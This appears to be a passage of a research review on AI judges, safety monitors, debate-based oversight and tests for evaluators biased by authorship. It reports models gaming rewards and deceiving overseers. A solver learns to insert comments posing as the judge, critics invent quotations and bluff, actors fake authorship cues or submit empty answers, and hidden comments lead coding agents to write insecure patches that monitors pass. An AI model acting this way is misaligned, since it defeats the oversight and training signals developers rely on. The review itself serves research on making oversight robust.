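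Tsui traces the self-correction blind spot to training data, which rarely shows a model correcting itself partway through an answer. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) asks why generating a piece of text suppresses a model's ability to detect errors in it, but Tsui had inserted the errors, so a model can have the blind spot without having generated the mistake.

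That explains why a model carries on after a mistake, but not why it gives a low risk rating when a user asks for one. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, but Khullar and colleagues found that monitors remained biased when they could reason, so the two effects probably have at least partly different causes. Consistency is the best-supported explanation for the ratings, though nobody has yet identified the mechanism inside the models.

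### The case for using authorship

A judge that considers the author isn't necessarily making a mistake. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) argue that the reliability of a source should affect how much an argument persuades us. Their approach uses Bayes' rule, which combines what we believed before seeing the evidence with the strength of that evidence:

odds of being right after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

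The strength of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Suppose one author is right 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right start at 9 to 1 for the first author and 1 to 1 for the second. A judge reads an answer from each and finds evidence that is three times likelier if the answer is right. The odds become 27 to 1 and 3 to 1, or probabilities of 0.96 and 0.75. The table also shows the case where the evidence is three times likelier if the answer is wrong.

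| Author's record | Evidence favors the answer | Evidence counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Right 50% of the time | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Someone who must choose between the two answers and can't check them further should use these figures. A judge that ignored who wrote them would discard useful information by rating two equally convincing answers the same. The experiments described above don't show that using such information is irrational, because they attach false labels to the work, and a true label can still be useful.

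The defence also implies that authorship should matter less when the judge can check the work well. In solution B of the running example, the solver wrote k(k+1) = k² − k. Suppose a judge checks this line and finds evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the line is wrong than if it is right. The probability that the line is right then falls below 1%, even if the more reliable author wrote it. A judge that still excused the line because of its author would be ignoring the evidence.

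The judges in these experiments don't seem to follow this calculation closely. All ten judges in the study by Chae and colleagues gave higher scores to "your own selection" than to "another language model", but ten models can't all be better than the average of the others. Claude preferred its own name on one of Popov's texts and a rival's on another, which is also hard to explain as knowledge of who writes well. Even when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma how accurate the advice was, it didn't weigh the advice properly. With its first answer hidden, Gemma adjusted its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule required when the advice disagreed with that answer, but by about the right amount when the advice agreed.

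There is also disagreement about which question the judge should answer. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) examines how the stated source of a political argument changes a model's rating of it. It reports that the same model, in different conversations, endorsed both judging an argument on its merits regardless of who makes it and taking the source of a policy position into account. These norms conflict only if both apply to the same score. The source can help someone decide whether to believe a claim they can't check, but it doesn't change whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises.

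### Why a sound judgment can make a bad reward or safety check

In training, the developer needs a score that separates an actor's good answers from its bad ones. The actor's record can't help, because it is the same for all of its answers, and using it can even shrink the difference between their scores. For the actor who is right half the time, a favorable reading of an answer gives a score 0.50 points higher than an unfavorable one. For the more reliable actor, the difference is only 0.21. Subtracting the actor's average score removes the advantage of a good record but leaves the difference unchanged.

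The actor may also learn to influence who the judge thinks wrote an answer. Suppose the less reliable author writes an answer that looks wrong and scores 0.25. The actor could raise the score to 0.75 by fixing the answer so that it looks right, or by leaving it unchanged and getting the judge to attribute it to the more reliable author. The judge's estimates were sensible when the authorship labels were true, but training on those estimates rewards the actor for making the labels false. Even without labels, the actor can use style and polish to make its answer look like the more reliable author's work.

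The danger in a safety check is that the monitor will approve a wrong action because its author has a good record. Suppose, as above, that 75% of right actions look right to the monitor and 75% of wrong actions look wrong. The monitor approves any action that is at least 70% likely to be right. Each author takes 1,000 actions.

The less reliable author takes 500 wrong actions, and the monitor blocks the 375 that look wrong. The more reliable author takes 100 wrong actions, and 75 of them look wrong. But the monitor still gives each of those a 75% chance of being right, so it blocks none of this author's actions.

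That may be acceptable if a wrong action does little harm, since blocking everything that looks wrong would also stop 225 of the author's 900 right actions. The developer could set a stricter pass mark if errors did more harm. The problem is larger when the author's record no longer describes its behavior. If an attacker tricks the trusted author into getting half of its actions wrong, the monitor will approve all 500 wrong ones until someone updates the record. A monitor that ignored the author would block 375 of them. A safety check is most useful when such an attack succeeds. Khullar and colleagues carried out this kind of attack by using hidden comments to make coding agents write insecure patches.

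A developer can also count the author's record twice. Suppose the judge reports odds of 27 to 1 for the more reliable author, and those odds already include the author's record. If the developer treats them as fresh evidence and multiplies them by the author's odds of 9 to 1, the result is 243 to 1, or 99.6%, when the evidence supports only 96.4%. The mistake is easy to make because a score doesn't show how much of it came from the author's record.

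### Blinding

Hiding the author from the judge is the most direct remedy. Saraf and colleagues recommend concealing the identity of models during evaluation, and Popov suggests scrambling filenames and other metadata. These steps are easy to implement and prevent false labels from changing the result. They don't hide the author's style, so a judge may still recognize its own work.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for judges to recognize their own work. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they neutralized the differences in style more completely. They suggest that a model can recognize its work at many levels of meaning. A judge may also agree with the reasoning in its own answer, in which case rewording would not remove the preference without changing the answer.

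For monitors, the simplest fix is to copy the action and the relevant history into a user turn in a new conversation. In the code experiment, GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.99 on its own patches this way. This takes more compute than asking a follow-up question, because the monitor can't reuse the computation already done for the agent's conversation. A new conversation avoids the largest bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, though it may not remove every bias.

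Blinding can remove information a monitor may need, such as whether the person who requested a deletion has permission to delete the file. The same command can be right from an administrator and wrong from a guest. Permission helps determine whether the action is right, but a reputation for competence doesn't. A developer can tell the monitor what the actor is allowed to do without revealing how good its past work was.

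If the author's record is useful for the final decision, the developer can add it after the blind judgment. In the example above, the judge would report only that the evidence is three times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. Whoever makes the decision would then multiply that figure once by the author's odds of being right, which gives a probability of 0.96 or 0.75. For training or a safety check, the developer could use the judge's figure alone.

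## Debate judges and the skill of the debaters

Hiding the author's name doesn't help a judge that can't check the work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue about the answer in front of a person or a weaker model, who then picks a winner. The judge has to follow the argument but doesn't have to work out the answer alone. However, the more skilled debater may win even when its answer is worse.

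### How debate is meant to work

Both models see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. One side's gain is the other's loss. For example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of the passport, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other's case.

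The debate proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time.

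Both debaters used the same search method, so neither was much more skilled than the other. Irving and colleagues say debate needs this rough equality, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies its opponent can't refute. They suggest *self-play*, in which a model debates a copy of itself. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* likewise describes the debaters as usually the same system arguing against itself.

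The comparison with the board game Go shows why it matters that debaters are equally skilled. Two strong players can settle whether a position favors Black by playing it out, and an amateur can check the result by counting the score. The amateur can also guess from the game which player is better, without understanding the individual moves. But if a professional takes the losing side against a beginner, the professional will probably win anyway, and the amateur will learn who plays better but little about the position.

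### A model of skill and truth

A small model separates the two influences on a verdict. Suppose that arguing for the truth is worth 1 on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p / (1 − p)). Skill adds the gap between the debaters, which counts as positive when the stronger one argues for the truth and negative when it argues against it:

log-odds of a correct verdict = 1 + skill gap in favor of the true side

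When the debaters are equally skilled, the judge is right 73% of the time. The table shows the judge's accuracy as the skill gap grows, with sides assigned at random.

| Skill gap | Stronger debater has the truth | Weaker debater has the truth | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 38% | 65% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

A small gap in skill between the debaters does little harm to the judge's accuracy. Once the gap exceeds 1, the stronger debater wins more than half the time even when it is wrong, and when the gap is very large, the judge does little better than chance.

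Researchers can measure skill and truth separately by having the debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides the second time. With a skill gap of 1.5, the log-odds of a correct verdict are 2.5 when the stronger debater defends the correct answer and −0.5 when the weaker one does. The average, 1, is the advantage of defending the correct answer, and half the difference, 1.5, is the skill gap. A debater who wins both times must be more persuasive, but if the same answer wins both times, it must have some advantage of its own.

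*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses two corresponding measures: a debater's win rate averaged over both sides, for persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy in debates between identical copies. In the model, with a gap of 1.5 between the debaters, the stronger one wins 77% of its debates, yet the judge is right 73% of the time when either debater argues against a copy of itself.

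### Rating persuasiveness by side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that wrote four arguments and used the most persuasive. The debaters gave only opening arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the model above, arguing for the true answer is therefore equivalent to a lead of 174 points, and a skill gap of 1.5 to a lead of 261.

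They then treated each debater as two players, one arguing for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Every debater had a higher rating when it argued for the correct answer. Because the same debater held both ratings, its general skill can't explain the difference. Either the truth itself helped, or the debaters were less able or less willing to argue for falsehoods. The second is a real possibility because developers had trained all of these models to be honest, among other things.

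The researchers also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, on tasks where only the debaters could read a source text. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, neither the ratings nor the accuracy varied much. In the model, accuracy stays at 73% when both debaters' skill increases by the same amount. A rise in accuracy therefore suggests that arguing for the true answer is a bigger advantage when the debaters are better, for instance because they find more useful quotations.

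An Elo rating of this kind measures how well a debater persuades one particular judge. GPT-3.5 received a lower rating than its general ability suggested, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the Gemini judges preferred the writing of their own model family. The study also used models that had not been trained to win debates. Kenton and colleagues called the effect of stronger debaters on accuracy relatively weak.

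### Debaters who are stronger than the judge

Two equally skilled debaters may both be far more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They gave each model one Elo rating as a debater and another as a judge, then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, judge ratings rose with general ability, while debater ratings stayed flat. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues say flat debater ratings are expected in an adversarial game. The model predicts the same when one system argues both sides, because any increase in its skill helps the false side as much as the true one.

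"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 Elo points above the overseer in general ability. It allows for a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. Debate's rate is much higher, but a judge who guessed between two answers would be right half the time. The debate estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

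In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how a weaker judge uses the arguments it receives in debate and in *consultancy*. In debate, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer argued without a critic.

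The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the solution for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
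| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections as if they were testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. But each pair met both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The gain for the largest Qwen pair shrank to 7.3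 points with a simpler prompt.

The judges in the successful pairs ended up about as accurate as their critics. These scores alone don't show that a judge is weighing the argument, because a judge that simply deferred to the critic would have matched its accuracy too. The high rates of checking make deference an unlikely explanation here. A judge that defers has no defense if the critic begins to mislead it.

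Later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs and speaking second

A model's skill at debating also varies with what it has to argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their opinions several times and dropped any question on which a model's opinion changed with the wording. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

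OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, even though it argued both sides of each question equally often. This is good evidence that persuasive skill affects verdicts. All four models also had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The support is limited, because the questions had no agreed answers and a model that firmly believed a falsehood would have the same advantage.

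In a second comparison, by contrast, GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own view, and rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Writing well and winning debates are therefore different skills, at least for these two judges.

Speaking second gave debaters an advantage unrelated to truth or general skill. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six match-ups. The second speaker can answer the first in every round and has the last word. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between taking turns and speaking simultaneously, so the size of this advantage probably depends on the judge and the questions. Irving and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested simultaneous statements, two debates with the order reversed,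 or extra points for the disadvantaged side, as in Go.

Despite these effects, the judge usually favored the same position on a question, no matter which model argued for it. In simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of the 24 judgments per question went to the same position. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own beliefs caused this. Such beliefs can hide both the skill of the debaters and the merits of the answers, and the model above leaves them out.

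### The same debaters with different judges

A year later, many of the same researchers kept the debaters equal and varied the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one. Each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

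| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect. At the usual threshold of .05, GPT-5.2's improvement is statistically significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance. Debate most clearly harmed Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. One model argued both sides, so a difference in the debaters' general skill can't explain these results. Even when the debaters are equally skilled, the judge has to be able to use their arguments.

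The improvement for people is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic, but the debate group began at 41.3% accuracy. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, the group's accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. People who heard from a single consultant didn't improve, but they began at 51.25%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy.

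The researchers also gave the model judges true or false beliefs in their instructions. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it began with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it began with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it began with false beliefs, but it still usually kept them. Judges with true and false beliefs saw the same arguments, so the verdicts depended heavily on what the judge already believed.

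### When both sides improve together

In self-play, training makes both debaters more persuasive, so the skill gap stays near zero and each copy wins about half the time, whether the judge becomes more or less accurate. If the advantage of arguing for the truth grows from 1 to 1.5 as the debaters improve, the judge's accuracy rises from 73% to 82%, but if it shrinks to 0.5, accuracy falls to 62%. Since the win rate measures neither skill nor accuracy, researchers have to test a model against other versions of itself to measure skill, and compare the verdicts with known answers to measure accuracy.

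In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could read only through quotations. Against other versions of the model, with sides swapped, its win rate rose from 31% to 67%. When the model debated a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A rise from 73% to 77%, for example, would mean that the advantage of arguing for the true answer, measured in log-odds, had grown from 1 to about 1.2.

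The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories, which may explain why they helped the judge. Refuting the opponent seemed to add little. When the judge read arguments for both answers from models that hadn't seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not make the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues found that a second judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first had, but agreed with it much less about the consultants, who may have learned to exploit the first judge's weaknesses.

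Debate roles can be unequal even when one model plays both. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Each role's reward was its share of the judge's votes. In early runs without word limits, the critic soon won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain subtle errors. Swapping sides wouldn't have removed the imbalance, because the critic's role was always to attack the solution.

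In the 2026 experiment, researchers paired solvers with critics from slightly earlier or later in training to check whether both roles were still improving. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25%. The win rate in self-play could have stayed steady despite this progress. Irving and colleagues had worried about a cycle in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a liar, but the experiment showed no clear cycling.

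The judge's verdicts tracked the right answers for much longer with debate than when the solver trained without a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge, often by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions did this.

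However, the critic didn't become a reliable guide to the truth. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting the length of its verdicts, the critic learned to invent quotations and bluff. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the critic for convincing the normal judge of the right verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, so persuading a judge of the right answer was clearly a different skill from knowing it. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which training improved the solver's accuracy while the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

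Equal skill may not be enough for harder questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater makes a case so complicated that its opponent knows there is a flaw but can only guess where. The honest debater could then lose all the advantage of having the truth, even against an identical copy of itself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents formal protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. These protocols address a gap in computing power, but a fallible judge may still favor the more persuasive debater.

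### Whether judges learn to recognize the better debater

The side-swapped debates show that persuasive skill changes verdicts, but not that training on debates teaches a judge to identify the stronger debater and side with it. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* points out that developers usually train the debaters and treat the judge as fixed, so few studies could show this.

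Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from two earlier studies. If those people had favored fluent debaters, the judge could have learned to favor them too. It never trained on debates by the Llama models it later judged, so it couldn't have learned which of them usually won. But the researchers didn't test whether it had learned to respond to debating skill in general.

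Whether a judge would learn to go by the debaters' skill instead of their arguments probably depends on how the debaters get their sides. If the training labels record the right answer and sides are assigned at random, the stronger debater is right half the time, and so is a judge that always sides with it. Recognizing the stronger debater then helps the judge only by showing whose arguments to discount. If the stronger debater chooses its side, its skill becomes a clue to the answer. When Gemini Pro 1.5 chose its side in the 2024 experiments, it picked the right answer 84% of the time on tasks without a hidden source text. If a debater with that record always faced a weaker opponent who had to take the other side, a judge could reach 84% accuracy by recognizing the stronger debater and ignoring the arguments, much as a checker can learn to trust the style of capable writers.

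## Tests that separate judging the actor from judging the action

A debate judge that is right 84% of the time may be following the arguments or just siding with the better debater, and its accuracy doesn't show which. The same is true of graders, critics and monitors. To find out what an evaluator responds to, a developer has to separate correctness from the actor's competence, for example by changing only the apparent author of a piece of work. The five tests below do this in different ways, and an evaluator can pass one and fail another.

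### Changing who finishes the work

The *completer swap* checks whether an evaluator's score for a step rises and falls with some solver's chance of success from that step. The developer starts with partial solutions in which people have marked each step as right or wrong, up to the first error. Several solvers each continue from every step many times, and the developer records each solver's success rate at each step. The developer then compares the evaluator's scores with each solver's success rates, separately for right and wrong steps.

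If the evaluator judges correctness, its scores for correct steps should correlate only weakly with any solver's success rate. In the running example, A and C are both correct, so a grader that scores A at 25% and C at 55% gives scores that track the weak solver's success rates (20% and 60%), not the strong solver's (95% and 92%). The test works only if the solvers differ like this, because if they all struggle with the same steps, the developer can't tell whose success the scores track.

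An evaluator may also give a difficult step a low score because it is uncertain whether the step is right. Its scores would then be low wherever most solvers struggle, even if it was trained only on correctness labels. The developer can remove much of this shared difficulty by subtracting the solvers' average success rate at each step from each solver's own rate. If the scores still correlate with one solver's adjusted rate, uncertainty is an unlikely explanation.

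Wrong labels can make a good evaluator look as if it is judging the solver's competence instead of the step's correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. If some steps labeled correct are wrong, solvers will succeed less often from those steps and a good evaluator will score the steps lower, so its scores will appear to follow the solvers' success.

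Researchers have run parts of this test separately. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared several solvers' results with human labels but not with a grader's scores. Qiao and colleagues compared a grader's scores with a weak solver's success but did not separate right steps from wrong ones. A full test would combine the two designs.

### Changing the apparent author

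In an *author swap*, the developer keeps the work the same but changes the cue about who wrote it, for example by reversing the labels on a pair of answers, as in the label experiments on judges. If the verdicts change consistently, the judge is using the labels. The developer doesn't need to know which answer is better to run this test.

However, a changed verdict doesn't show that the judge treats the label as a sign of competence. Marioriyad and colleagues also labeled answers as old (from 1950) or new (from 2025). On factual answers, the dates moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points towards the newer label, while the "human" and "language model" labels moved them by only 6. The dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices between short stories by 71 points, though its reasons never mentioned them. A developer who tests only author labels could mistake a general sensitivity to labels for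 a belief about authors, so the test should include labels unrelated to skill.

The average shift can also hide changes in individual verdicts. If reversing the labels moves 20 verdicts towards the expert and 20 away, the average shift is zero even though 40 verdicts changed. The developer should therefore report both the average shift and the number of changed verdicts.

Style is harder to swap than a name, because rephrasing an answer can also drop a step or make the argument clearer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained an actor against a process reward model and then rephrased its answers, which removed 43% of the gain in reward. If the rephrasing left the reasoning intact, that part of the gain came from wording, but someone has to check that the content is still the same.

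An author swap can't detect an evaluator that became policy-relative only through its training target. For example, a grader that has learned one solver's success rates and ignores author labels passes the author swap but fails the completer swap.

### Splitting scores by author and correctness

Developers often check an evaluator by comparing its average scores for right and wrong answers. If the answers come from authors who differ in skill, developers should also make this comparison within each skill group. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers from each group.

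| Authors | Answers that are right | Average score when right | Average score when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Weak | 30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both | 120 | 0.875 | 0.35 | 0.525 |

The overall difference of about 0.53 is larger than the difference in either group because strong authors wrote 90 of the 120 right answers and weak authors wrote 70 of the 80 wrong ones. Comparing right answers with wrong ones therefore largely compares strong authors with weak ones.

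Suppose every answer gets exactly its group's average score, and the developer accepts anything above 0.6. The evaluator then accepts all 120 right answers and rejects 70 of the 80 wrong ones, so it is correct 95% of the time. But it accepts all ten of the strong authors' wrong answers. A pass mark of 0.75 would reject those ten in this simplified case, but real scores vary within each group. If each group's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a random right answer would outscore a random wrong one about 95% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time among strong authors' answers. The overall figure would badly mislead a developer who planned to use the evaluator on a strong actor.

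An evaluator shows signs of policy-relativity when it scores equally right or equally wrong work differently depending on the author. In the table, strong authors score 0.1 higher than weak authors when both are right and 0.4 higher when both are wrong. The 0.4 gap might arise because strong authors' errors are harder to spot, not because the evaluator favors strong authors. That is the better-supported explanation for the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. The table shows where the evaluator fails but not why. Changing the author attributed to the same wrong answers would show how much of the gap comes from cues about who wrote them.

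The developer should also compare authors on the same problems, because if strong authors tackle harder problems, that alone could change their scores. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers recognize right answers more often on easier problems, while their detection of wrong answers has no consistent relationship with difficulty. One checker that Gupta and Joshi cite rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

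Strong authors' errors also take more work to collect. A test can need 100 wrong answers to estimate, with a standard error of five percentage points, the share that an evaluator catches. The weak authors in the table produce that many in about 140 attempts, but the strong ones need 1,000, and someone has to check which of those answers are wrong.

Elo ratings that treat each debater as two players, one for each side, apply the same idea to debate. All these versions can miss a cue, such as fluency, that varies with correctness within a group.

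### Comparing with a baseline that never sees the answer

A developer can also build a predictor that uses only the question or only the author's record, and measure how much more accurate the evaluator is. In the table above, a predictor that calls every strong author's answer right and every weak author's answer wrong is correct 80% of the time. If an evaluator that reads the answers is correct 82% of the time, reading them has added only two percentage points of accuracy.

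Such baselines can be strong. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a language model's internal activations, read after it had processed a question but before it had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be right. The predictors were trained on trivia questions but also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they were more accurate than the models' stated confidence. The experiments covered three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

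*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) explains how a dataset can make a question-only predictor look better than it should. Some subjects produce more errors than others, so a predictor can do well by recognizing the subject. It can also do well by learning which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys. For example, a key that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks other correct answers as false. The paper calls a predictor that relies on such patterns "question-aware" instead of "model-aware", and proposes a measure of how much they contribute to its performance on a given dataset.

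The strictest comparison uses answers to the same question. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used it to test whether false statements in a model's reasoning make its final answer less reliable, or whether hard questions produce more of both false statements and wrong answers. It sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, checked the facts in them, and compared how often the final answer was right with and without a false statement. It left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, whether or not the reasoning contained a false statement. Answers that followed false statements were still less likely to be right, so difficulty didn't explain the whole relationship.

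One test is to have the evaluator score a right and a wrong answer to the same question by the same author. A baseline that sees only the question and the author's record can't do better than chance. An evaluator that does better must be using something in the answer, but that could be its length or style. A grader that predicts whether the solver will succeed would also pass, because it reads the steps too.

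### Repeating the tests on each new actor

An evaluator's test results describe how it performs on the outputs used in the test, and training changes the actor's outputs. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of answers. They cite a process reward model that was trained once and then lost accuracy as the actor continued to learn. A developer should therefore collect new work from each version of the actor, determine which of it is correct, and rerun the other four tests. Policy-relativity is likely if scores rise between versions while the work is no more correct, and the completer or author swap shows that the scores depend on the solver or the cue.

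*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows how to track an evaluator in this way. The researchers trained models to write code and used a second language model to predict whether the code would pass each of its tests. They also ran the tests, so they could measure the second model's accuracy throughout training. They note that these figures can't be used to rank two evaluators, because each one scored a different actor's changing outputs. To compare evaluators, a developer also needs a fixed set of answers that all of them score.

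A new version of the actor can fail soon after the previous one passed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers added a fault to an arithmetic checker that made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". An actor trained against this checker was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a sound checker. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the actor learned to submit empty answers. It settled on them within about 170 steps, so tests on widely spaced versions of the actor would have missed the change until it was complete.

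These collapses don't involve competence, since an empty answer shows no skill. So a drop in the evaluator's accuracy isn't enough to establish policy-relativity.

### Changing the training data

If an evaluator fails these tests, the developer can change its training. The table compares six changes by what each one removes. It omits refitting a grader to a new solver by quantile regression, because that makes the scores follow the new solver more closely.

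| Change | Removes | Can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from several completers | Some of the effect of one completer's skill | Errors that every completer repairs |
| Independent step labels | Dependence on a completer's success | The labeler's own mistakes and biases |
| Data matched for author skill | The link between an author's style and being right | Cues that vary within one author's work |
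| Errors planted in capable writers' work | The link between polish and being right | Signs that an error was planted |
| Hidden authorship | Names and places in a conversation | Style |
| Fresh data as the actor changes | The gap between old outputs and current ones | Any fault in the new labels |

Direct evidence supports using several completers. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept a step's label only if a weak and a strong completer agreed on it. They tested this on solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, with eight rollouts per step. Labels matched the human ones 78.2% of the time for the weak completer, 83.4% for the strong one, and 94.1% when the two agreed. Pairing two weak completers gave only 82.3% and two strong ones 85.6%, so the difference in skill mattered more than the number of completers. Using more than two brought no significant improvement.

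The 94.1% covers only the labels that the filter kept. In the running example, the strong completer almost always labels B correct despite its sign error, so the filter can almost never label B as an error. The filter discards B when the weak completer fails, which happens about two thirds of the time, and otherwise keeps it as a correct step. With equal numbers of steps like A and B, 71% of the kept labels would be right, slightly below the weak completer's 75%. The method works better for errors that the strong completer can't easily repair.

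Wang and colleagues trained a grader on about 5,000 filtered samples and used its scores to choose answers from three solvers with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The grader also beat the previous best result for finding human-labeled errors in visual reasoning by 3.9 points. These results suggest that the grader is useful with different solvers, but showing that its scores no longer depend on any solver would require a completer swap.

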